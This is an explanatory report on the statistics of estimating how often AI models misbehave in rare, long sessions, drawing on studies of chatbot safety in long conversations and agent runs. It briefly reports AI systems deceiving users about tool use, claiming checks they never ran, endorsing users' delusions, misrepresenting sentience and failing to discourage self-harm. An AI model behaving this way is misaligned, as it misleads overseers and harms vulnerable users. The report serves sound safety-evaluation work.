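# Estimating how often AI systems misbehave in rare, long sessions

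## What is being estimated, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

People hold conversations with language models that run for hundreds of messages, and AI agents (models that act through software tools) work on one task for hours. Most of these sessions go well, but in a few the model gives dangerous instructions or reports running a check it never ran. Estimating how often that happens is a problem in rare-event statistics, like estimating the risk of a complication that a surgeon has never seen. Long sessions make the problem harder because they are a small part of what people do with a model, so a random sample contains few of them, and each one takes far more work to produce and read than a single question and answer.

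### Sessions, turns and failures

A turn is one user message or tool result, together with the model's reply. A session is all the turns in one continuous interaction with a model. A prefix is everything in a session up to a given point.

A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to many different endings, and the bad ones may be very uncommon. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models. When they always took the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it makes the model show the behavior, and for many of these requests it was small but not zero.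 The experiment covers single answers. In a session, the model samples again at every turn, and each answer affects what comes next.

The evaluator decides what counts as misbehavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic by researchers at OpenAI, tracked 20 categories that covered disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. A judge (a model, a classifier or a person) labels each transcript as a failure or not, so the choice of judge is part of the definition. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, which flags borderline replies, gives a higher rate for the same model. Kaur also argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model at all, because it also depends on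 the scoring rule, the threat model, the sampling protocol and the procedure used to elicit the behavior.

A misbehavior rate also has to be defined over a population of sessions, called the reference distribution, which is usually the use that the developer expects after release. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the target as P(C(M(x))) with x drawn from D, which is the probability that a detector C flags the output of a model M on an input x from a distribution D. The formula has a fixed input, whereas a user on turn 80 of a long session is reacting to 79 earlier replies, so D has to describe how people respond as well as what they first ask. D also has to include the right mix of people. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare-event estimation, defines its target for a population in which a given fraction of users is adversarial, and changing that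 fraction changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

The long-session regime is the small share of sessions that have more turns, or run longer, than ordinary tests usually cover. The evaluator chooses the threshold, which might be 100 turns for a chatbot or eight hours for a coding agent.

### The rate as a sum over session lengths

Write L for the length of a session, w(L) for the share of sessions in the reference distribution that have this length, and r(L) for the share of those sessions that contain at least one failure. The overall rate p is then

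p = Σ w(L) × r(L), summed over all lengths L.

Take an invented case with only two lengths. One percent of sessions are long, and 1 in 1,000 of these fails. The other 99% are short, and one in a million of these fails. So

p = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00001099,

or about 1.1 failures per 100,000 sessions. The long sessions account for 1.0 of that 1.1, which is about 91% of all failures.

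Making the short sessions perfectly safe would cut the overall rate by only 9%. The shares w(L) matter as much as the failure rates. If long sessions were 2% of use instead of 1%, the overall rate would nearly double, to 2.1 per 100,000, with no change in the model's behavior. An evaluator who measures the failure rates accurately can therefore still get the overall rate wrong by misjudging how often people will run long sessions.

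The formula holds whether or not r(L) rises with length, but there is some reason to expect a rise. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe first turns did not guarantee safety later in conversations of about 100 turns.

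Longer sessions would fail more often even if the model never got worse, because they have more turns in which to fail. To separate this effect from any worsening of the model, we can use the hazard, which is the chance of a failure at a given turn if there has been none before it. With a constant hazard h, a session of T turns fails with probability 1 − (1 − h)^T, which is close to T × h when h is tiny. Suppose the long sessions in the example have 300 turns and the short ones 5. The hazard is then about 3.3 in a million per turn for long sessions and 0.2 in a million for short ones. Of the thousandfold gap in failure rates, a factor of 60 comes from the number of turns and a factor of about 17 from the higher risk at each turn.

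### Per turn, per session or per user

The same failures can give very different failure rates, depending on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions of ten turns, for a total of 10,000 sessions and 100,000 turns, and 20 of those turns are failures. All 20 could fall in five sessions belonging to four users, or each could involve a different user.

| | 20 failing turns in 5 sessions of 4 users | 20 failing turns in 20 sessions of 20 users |
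| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-turn rate | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Per-session rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Per-user rate | 0.4% | 2% |

The per-turn rate is the same in both cases, but the number of people affected differs by a factor of five. Per-user rates also grow with the time window, because someone who uses a model for a year has more chances to encounter a failure than someone who uses it for a week.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a real example, though it counts signs of distress in users rather than model failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thinking, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. These last two figures are not fully comparable, because the message count includes implicit signs and the user count includes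 only explicit ones.

For failures of the model itself, *TAF-MED* (2026) tested whether models keep refusing unsafe medical guidance when a user says they intend to treat themselves. Across 4,000 conversations of three turns each, the share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Overall, 47% of replies were unsafe, but at least 71% of conversations contained a failure, because 1,054 were unsafe at the first turn and another 1,789 became unsafe later. The drop at the third turn does not lower the per-session rate, since a session that has already produced unsafe guidance counts as a failure however it ends.

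The denominator also determines which sessions end up in the sample. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from production traffic and graded only the final reply after each one. A 300-turn session is therefore 60 times as likely as a five-turn session to supply any given sampled turn. With the lengths assumed above, long sessions would make up 1% of sessions but supply about 38% of the sampled turns. This covers late turns well, but it produces a per-turn rate. If each failing session in the example contained exactly one failing turn, that rate would be about 1.4 per million turns, compared with 11 per million sessions. Converting the per-turn rate to a per-session rate requires knowing how failures cluster within sessions, which cannot be learned from a sample of isolated turns.

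### How many sessions plain sampling needs

Plain sampling (also called Monte Carlo) means drawing sessions at random from the reference distribution and counting the failures. In the example, a random test of 10,000 sessions would contain about 100 long sessions, which would yield 0.1 failures on average. The 9,900 short ones would add another 0.01. About nine times in ten, such a test would contain no failures.

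The general formula follows from the binomial distribution. In n independent sessions the number of failures has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The estimated rate is that number divided by n, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 100/p sessions, and *SCARCE* gives the same rule of thumb. At p = 1 in 100,000, that is about ten million sessions. Halving the error takes four times as many.

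| Random sessions | Long sessions among them | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.11 | 302% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 95% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11 | 30% | 0.002% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 110 | 10% | practically zero |

Comparing two models' failure rates takes just as much sampling. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and wanted to know whether the training had made insecure code rarer. With 2,000 samples from each version, they typically saw no failures from either, so they could not tell which was safer. Counting failures took a few hundred thousand samples to settle the question. Each sample was a single line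 of code, and running the same number of 300-turn sessions would take far more compute.

Most test sets are not random samples of real use. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release suite as a mix of prompts that developers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial, and add that models can often recognize such prompts as tests. Hard cases help developers find weaknesses but don't show how often failures occur in real use. OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model at 92% compliant on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, and warned that error rates on such sets do not represent average traffic. Converting the remaining 8% into a rate for real use would also require knowing how often conversations like these occur.

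### What a test with no failures can show

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple formula for this limit, called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. At a true rate p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

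After 10,000 clean sessions, the evaluator in the example can claim a rate below 30 per 100,000. This upper bound is correct but not very useful, because it is about 27 times the true rate of 1.1 per 100,000.

Drug-safety practice also applies the rule to subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The long sessions are a natural subgroup here, but there were only about 100 of them, so the ceiling on their failure rate is 3%, while the true rate is 0.1%. A report of "no failures in 10,000 sessions" is therefore compatible with a model that fails in one out of 34 long sessions.

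When no failures appear, a larger sample lowers only the upper end of the interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for counts, and notes that its lower end stays at zero when the sample contains no failures. (With 5% split between the two ends, its upper limit is nearer 3.7/n than 3/n.) Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate" and cite an anti-scheming study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 930.

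All of this assumes independent trials. Turns in one session aren't independent, because they share a user, a topic and a history, and a session that is going well tends to keep going well. The safe value of n is therefore the number of sessions, or less if many of them are variations on one script. With 100 sessions of 300 turns, putting n = 30,000 into the formula would give an unjustified ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per turn.

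Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two candidate rates, one half the other. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower. A ratio of 1 would mean the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Kaur gets 0.77. For the running example's rate and half that rate, 10,000 clean sessions give 0.95, and halving the odds of the higher rate would take about 126,000 clean sessions. Kaur also finds that 100,000 independent trials are too few to halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the example's rate is just below that. Kaur works with single prompts, so applying the result to sessions is an extension, but the algebra is the same if the sessions are independent.

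Clean results are more informative where failures are more common. If 1 in 1,000 long sessions fails, about 1,400 clean long sessions would halve the odds.

### Why such small rates matter

Whether a rate of 1.1 in 100,000 is negligible depends on the number of sessions and on how bad each failure is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. They show that this difference in scale alone can cause a test to miss failures, even when its queries come from the same distribution as real use. They measure aggregate risk as the probability that at least one of n queries goes wrong, 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i.

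The same formula works for independent sessions. In the example, a model has about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-session test without a failure. Its chance of completing its first million sessions in real use without a failure is about 1 in 60,000.

OpenAI has more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion people had one session a week at the example's rate, about 11,000 sessions would fail every week, 10,000 of them long. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but even one failure could be too many if it involved help with a weapon, and the evaluator would then need to measure rates far below any in the example. Alignment Research Center considers the possibility of catastrophic behavior so rare that even billions of samples might not contain a case.

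### Getting more information from each session

Nobody can run ten million long sessions for every new model, so evaluators look for ways to learn more from the sessions they can run. Researchers have tested most of these methods only on single responses, so applying them to whole sessions largely goes beyond what has been tested.

- Stratified sampling draws long sessions on purpose and then weights them by their true share of use, which in the example replaces ten million random sessions with about 100,000 long ones (still 30 million turns, at 300 turns each).
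- In replay, the evaluator gives a new model a recorded prefix from real use and generates only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did, so a late turn costs little more than an early one.
- Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution that is richer in failures and corrects for this with weights, a method with which Angell and colleagues matched plain sampling on single responses using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.
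- Splitting copies partial sessions that have moved closer to failure while keeping account of their probability, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this idea to partly written text.
- Extreme-value methods, such as the one that Jones and colleagues use, fit a curve to the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extend it to the much larger number of queries in real use.

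## Do failures really concentrate in long sessions?

Long sessions account for 91% of the failures in the running example, but only because the example assumes that they fail more often. If that isn't true of real models, an evaluator has much less reason to spend effort on reaching long sessions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works alone for very long periods and took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. The company notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take such actions, and that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Neither this account nor OpenAI's August 2025 warning about long conversations includes a failure rate.

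A higher failure rate in long sessions could have three explanations. More turns give the model more chances to fail. A long history may also change the model's behavior, for instance by making it lose track of an instruction. Or people with unusual needs may stay longer, and the model might fail with them in sessions of any length.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Write h(t) for the hazard at turn t, the risk of a first failure there. The survival curve S(t) gives the share of sessions that are still free of failure after turn t. To get past turn t, a session has to get through every turn up to it, so, in the notation of Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*,

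S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The table shows the share of sessions with at least one failure for two invented models. Model A has a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 per turn. Model B has a hazard of t in a million at turn t, so it rises from 1 in a million at turn 1 to 500 in a million at turn 500.

| Session length | Model A (constant hazard) | Model B (rising hazard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
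| 10 turns | 0.010% | 0.0055% |
| 19 turns | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 100 turns | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 500 turns | 0.50% | 12% |

A ten-turn test can hardly distinguish these models. In 100,000 such sessions, an evaluator would expect 10 failures from A and 5.5 from B, and chance alone moves counts like these by two or three in either direction. If the test did show a difference, it would favor B, which is far worse at 500 turns. A hundred sessions of 500 turns would use a twentieth as many turns and would produce about 0.5 failures from A and 12 from B.

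Real sessions have different lengths, and most end without a failure. When a session ends safely at turn 10, we can't tell what would have happened at turn 11, so statisticians call it censored. Dropping it from the data would throw away ten safe turns, and counting it as a safe 50-turn session would add 40 turns that never happened.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both mistakes. At each turn, the evaluator estimates the hazard by dividing the number of first failures by the number of sessions still running. Putting these hazards into the formula above gives the survival curve.

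Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 sessions. One fails at turn 5, 900 end safely after turn 10, and one of the remaining 99 fails at turn 50. Estimated survival to turn 50 is (1 − 1/1,000) × (1 − 1/99), or 98.9%, so the estimated failure rate is 1.1%. Dividing failures by sessions gives 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The 0.2% is the per-session rate when people stop whenever they like, while the 1.1% estimates the rate if every session continued to turn 50. The 1.1% is very uncertain because it depends heavily on a single failure among 99 sessions.

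### Who stays for 300 turns?

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that sessions that stopped early would have faced the same hazard as those that continued. This assumption is doubtful for chatbots, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose that, in the running example, differences between users explain the whole gap in hazard between long and short sessions. 1% of users have a hazard of 3.3 per million from their first turn and always stay for 300 turns, while the other 99% have a hazard of 0.2 per million and leave after five. Across all sessions, the hazard is then 0.23 per million up to turn 5 and 3.3 per million afterwards, a 14-fold jump, although no user's hazard has changed. If every session ran for 300 turns, about 1 in 14,000 would fail, because most users would keep their low hazard. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would put that rate at about 1 in 1,000.

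The cause doesn't affect today's overall rate, since r(L) already reflects whoever runs sessions of length L, but it matters when people change how they use a model. If the share of long sessions doubles from 1% to 2% and length itself makes the model worse, the overall rate rises from 1.1 to 2.1 failures per 100,000 sessions. If the additional long sessions come from ordinary users whose hazard stays at 0.2 per million, the rate rises only to about 1.2.

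Selection can also make the hazard fall, because the sessions most likely to fail do so early and those that remain are less likely to fail. *TAF-MED*, the test of unsafe medical guidance in three-turn conversations, may contain an example. Of the 2,915 conversations that were safe at the first turn, 1,565 (54%) failed at the second. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (17%) failed at the third. The per-turn rate doesn't show this drop in new failures, because most of the unsafe third replies came in conversations that had already failed.

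### What real conversations show

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median conversation has 14 messages but the average is about 82, so the shorter half of the conversations contains at most 9% of the messages.

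The researchers used a language model to label every message with codes from a set of 28. It labeled 21.2% of the chatbot's messages, for example, as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, the labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

They then ran a regression that predicted how many messages remained in a conversation after a given message, controlling for that message's relative position. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer.

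The regression predicts session length from behavior, not the other way around, although people often have this kind of result in mind when they say that long chats are dangerous. The safeguards may have weakened over time, as Moore and colleagues suggest, or these users may have been inclined to stay anyway. The failures may also have lengthened the sessions by keeping users talking, which would partly explain any concentration of failures in long sessions. Because the study includes only people who reported harm, it can't show how often long sessions go wrong in general.

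An overlapping team then tested the effect of length directly, using the same logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people to newer models. Each history is a window of up to 20 messages. The new model answers every user message in the window, and a judge scores each reply for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion or claiming a special bond with the user. The model's replies are never added to the history, so each test starts from the original transcript.

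To measure the effect of length, the researchers kept the window the same and added earlier messages from the same conversation before it, using one model, GPT-5.4. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 additional messages.

Replaying the same user message with more or less history rules out two of the three explanations. Each test covers a single reply, so the number of chances to fail is constant, and the user is the same in both versions. Selection is still a problem, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. The researchers therefore repeated part of the analysis on a fixed set of windows.

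They also checked whether the model was just copying bad behavior from the earlier replies, which other models had written. For this they fitted the equation

chance of the behavior = a + b × (added messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing the behavior ÷ 10%).

The coefficient b is the effect of another 100 messages when the share of bad earlier replies stays the same. It was about +6 percentage points for relationship behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, and about +4 points for delusional ones. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. Moore and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero for sycophancy or actively facilitating harm.

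This is good evidence that a long history can change how a model behaves, but it is less clear how far the result generalizes. The self-harm histories came from only six people. The added messages came from the conversations of people in a delusional spiral, so the experiment measures the effect of adding that kind of history, and a 400-message session about tax law might have no effect.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

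DelusionEval also reran GPT-4o, the model that had written most of the original replies. GPT-4o behaved much better than the transcripts would suggest.

| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked these windows for their harmful content. Suppose a prefix leads to a bad reply half the time. If researchers keep only the transcripts with the bad reply, the original rate is 100% by construction, but rerunning the same model will give about 50%.

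Selection may not account for the whole gap. Other models wrote some of the original replies, and the replay leaves out features the original product may have had, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or memory of earlier conversations. The researchers therefore warn that their test may understate the rates in some real products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examines a related problem, using 56 conversations of 20 turns to compare replies from programming interfaces, which researchers normally use for tests, with replies from the chat products people use.

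### Simulated conversations

With simulated users, the evaluator decides who talks to the model and for how long. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a framework called SIM-VAIL to simulate 30 types of user, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky action. Each type talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, and a judge scored every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

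Scores rose on average as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. But conversations varied a lot, and Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted them into four groups: those that stayed at low risk throughout, those that escalated gradually, those that escalated right after the first turn, and those that got worse and then recovered.

Because the experimenters assigned every user type to every chatbot, the rise can't come from risky users choosing to talk for longer. However, some conversations ended before the ten-turn limit because the simulated user could stop if it judged that the chatbot had violated a policy. The worst conversations therefore tended to drop out of the later averages, which would make the measured rise too small.

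A more serious problem in the other direction is that the model playing the user, which was instructed to probe for weaknesses, may have pushed harder at turn 8 than at turn 2. If so, the scores would rise even if the chatbot responded to each message exactly as it would have at the start.

Multi-turn tests often make later turns harder, so their results don't isolate the effect of length. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 12-turn scripts in which the user begins to express delusional ideas at turns 4–6 and becomes fixed in them at turns 7–9, so later turns are harder by design. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, acknowledges that the drop in safety it finds over multiple turns reflects both longer dialogues and stronger attacks.

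*AI Psychosis* (2026) provides stronger evidence by changing the chatbot's replies. It covers 3,500 simulated conversations of 34 turns each, with three model families, and keeps a running score of how delusional the user's language is. The escalation was substantially weaker when the chatbot's replies took this score into account. That would not have happened if the user was going to escalate regardless, so the replies must contribute to the escalation. However, the user's language is only indirect evidence of how often the model fails.

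### Some models become more careful

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London found that length can have the opposite effect. They tested five models with an invented user called Lee, who believes that reality is a computer simulation, and compared the models' behavior at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns.

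According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the least safe. GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness at the start but called itself an emergent mind by the end. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, and they became more cautious as the conversation went on. Claude eventually urged Lee, the simulated user, to stop chatting and call someone.

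The study used only one invented user, which is weak evidence for a general claim about length. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticizes it for covering only five models and for using an adaptive script that was not tightly controlled. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that models don't necessarily get worse as sessions get longer.

This is harder to reconcile with DelusionEval, where GPT-5.4, a later model from the same developer as GPT-5.2, did get worse. Both results could be right. Lee became more delusional as the chat went on, which gave a careful model more signs that something was wrong. The histories in DelusionEval mostly contain replies from GPT-4o, which had often gone along with the user, and a model that reads such a history may do the same. If this explains the difference, the direction of the effect depends on the content of the history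 as well as on the model, and an evaluator can't assume one value of r(L) for all long sessions.

Results on factual accuracy are mixed too. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested models on yes/no questions in increasingly long conversations. Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every condition. Qwen2.5 became less accurate when the conversation contained misleading content, and it also said "I don't know" less often, so it was more often confidently wrong.

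### The hazard can take several shapes

A few studies have measured when the first failure occurs. The largest, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as the failure. The study included 84,540 runs, varying factors such as the agent's assigned persona and whether it could see what other agents were doing.

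In total, 17.6% of agents gave in, including 6.2% at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at 6.2%, about 72% would have given in by step 20. The two published figures imply an average hazard of about 0.7% per step over the remaining 19 steps, so in this task the risk was much higher at the first step than on average afterward.

The shape of the hazard curve differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked once early and again late for Llama-3.1-8B. A test that stopped after five steps would have missed Llama's second peak. The task is a toy and the models are old or small, so these results are only weak evidence about misbehavior in current agents. But they show that a single growth curve won't fit every model.

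Li and colleagues studied a different failure, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They challenged nine models with up to eight adversarial follow-ups, for 36,951 turns in total, and treated conversations that were still correct at the end as censored. An abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure, but the total change since the start of the conversation seemed to protect the model.

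Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which a model gets better at coping with shifts after it has coped with several. Selection could produce the same pattern. A conversation can build up a lot of change only if the model gets through the earlier changes without failing, and the conversations that get that far may involve questions on which the model was never likely to waver. These explanations are hard to separate with this data because no one assigned the amount of earlier change at random.

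In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tracked ordinary instruction-following in dialogues of up to 50 turns. The user kept adding, changing and dropping requirements, and each dialogue ended after three failures in a row. The share of dialogues still running fell most steeply at turns 4–5 and 11–12. Half of the dialogues had ended by about turn 15 for the best models and about turn 10 for the others. Some of the early drop comes from the stopping rule, since no dialogue could end before turn 3. Jia and colleagues attribute the drops to the growing load of topics and instructions, so the task was getting harder as well as longer.

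### Which designs can separate the causes?

| Design | What it rules out | What it still mixes together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare failure rates of short and long sessions in logs | Nothing | Number of turns, kind of user, effect of history |
| Compare hazards at early and late turns in logs | Number of turns | Kind of user, effect of history |
| Assign simulated users to conversations of a fixed length | Kind of user and, with turn-by-turn scores, number of turns | Effect of history, harder messages at later turns |
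| Give a model the same user message after a short and a long prefix | Number of turns, kind of user | Length of the history, content of the history |

An evaluator who has only logs can adjust for the kind of user with a hazard regression. The data have one row for every turn of every session, up to the first failure or the end. Bogdanov and colleagues used the form

log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = a(t) + b × x,

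where a(t) lets each turn have its own baseline risk and x describes the conditions of the run. In their experiment, the regression showed that telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, compared with an adult persona. In usage logs, x could describe the user and the topic. This adjusts only for what the evaluator has recorded, and a user's state of mind is usually not in the data.

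Comparing each person's long sessions with their own short ones would control for stable differences between people, including unrecorded ones. The logs from the 19 harmed users contain about 250 conversations per person, so they could in principle allow this comparison. But the comparison would not control for differences between days. For example, someone in crisis may both talk for longer and say things that are harder to answer well.

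Randomizing session length would be more convincing. A developer could offer a fresh session at turn 50 to a random half of its users and compare the two groups over the following turns. In a laboratory, an evaluator could put the same risky request after 10, 100 and 300 turns of ordinary, unrelated conversation, which would separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. None of the studies above did either.

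### Few experiments go beyond 50 turns

Evaluators also know little about late turns because they rarely test them. Jia and colleagues list five earlier multi-turn benchmarks for instruction-following, whose dialogues average between 3 and 7 turns. The studies of failure over time use longer conversations, but most are still short.

| Study | Longest conversation |
| --- | --- |
| *TAF-MED* | 3 turns |
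| Li and colleagues | 8 follow-ups |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues (SIM-VAIL) | 10 turns |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 12 turns |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | 20 steps |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | 20 turns |
| *AI Psychosis* | 34 turns |
| Jia and colleagues | 50 turns |
| Nicholls and colleagues | 116 turns |
| Moore and colleagues (DelusionEval) | about 200 turns of history, then one new reply |

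DelusionEval reaches furthest into a conversation, but the model writes only one reply at that point, so the experiment can't show how the model's own mistakes would affect its later ones. The main test stops at 20 messages because removing personal details from longer histories was not feasible and running them cost much more.

All of these studies also measure behaviors common enough to count in a modest sample. In DelusionEval's main test, GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in at most 0.4% of the replies tested for it. DelusionEval detected no effect of length on that behavior, but with so few cases it would probably have missed even a large effect. The hazard in the running example is about a thousand times lower, at 3.3 per million turns, and no experiment has measured how a hazard that small changes over a session.

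## What can usage logs and replayed conversations tell us?

Experiments rarely reach late turns, but real users do, and developers keep logs of their sessions. The logs show how long sessions run, which gives the shares w(L) in the formula for the overall rate. Before anyone uses a new model, developers can also replay logged sessions up to a given turn and have the model continue from there, which can give a rough idea of how often it will fail.

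### How long real sessions run

Most chatbot conversations are short. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections, consist of a single message and its reply. In the 4,000 customer-service conversations that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyzed, the median was three user messages and the 95th percentile was ten.

The number of turns in a coding agent's session depends on what counts as a turn. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median session had three user messages, but after each message the agent calls tools and reads the results on its own. If each tool result starts a new turn, the number of turns is roughly the number of model calls.

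| Per Copilot session | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User messages | 3 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Model calls | 15 | 40.6 | 100.5 |
| Minutes | 4.2 | 62.6 | 177.8 |

About a tenth of these coding sessions pass 100 turns, a length that very few chats reach. Running time is a less reliable measure of session length. In sessions with more than one user message, the median share of time spent waiting for the user was 80%, so an eight-hour session may contain little work by the model.

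Other samples give different lengths. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four user prompts, each followed by around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) publishes almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Its totals imply averages of about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session, and the tool-call figure is more than twice the Copilot average. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports a median of ten user messages in a mix of public datasets and logs from one company's assistant. The typical number of user prompts therefore varies about threefold between these samples, and the share of very long sessions could vary more.

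The length of the longest runs can also change quickly while typical runs stay the same. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median time Claude Code worked before stopping stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then fell somewhat. An evaluator who measured the share of long sessions in October would have needed to measure it again by January.

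### What the logs leave out

Even a developer's own logs cover only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, the API (through which other companies' software uses the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of this missing traffic, especially Codex, probably contains many long sessions. Deleted chats may be missing too. When a product carries memories from one chat to the next, the log may show a month-long exchange as dozens of short sessions.

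If the log in the running example were missing half of the long sessions but none of the short ones, its failure rate would be 0.6 per 100,000 sessions instead of 1.1. Sampling more sessions from the log would not correct this error.

Anthropic can't measure session length in API traffic because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. Its Claude Code figures cover only interactive use, although Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer abandons the agent's output entirely. Baumann and colleagues expect this omission to make agents look more successful than they are, and it may also hide misbehavior.

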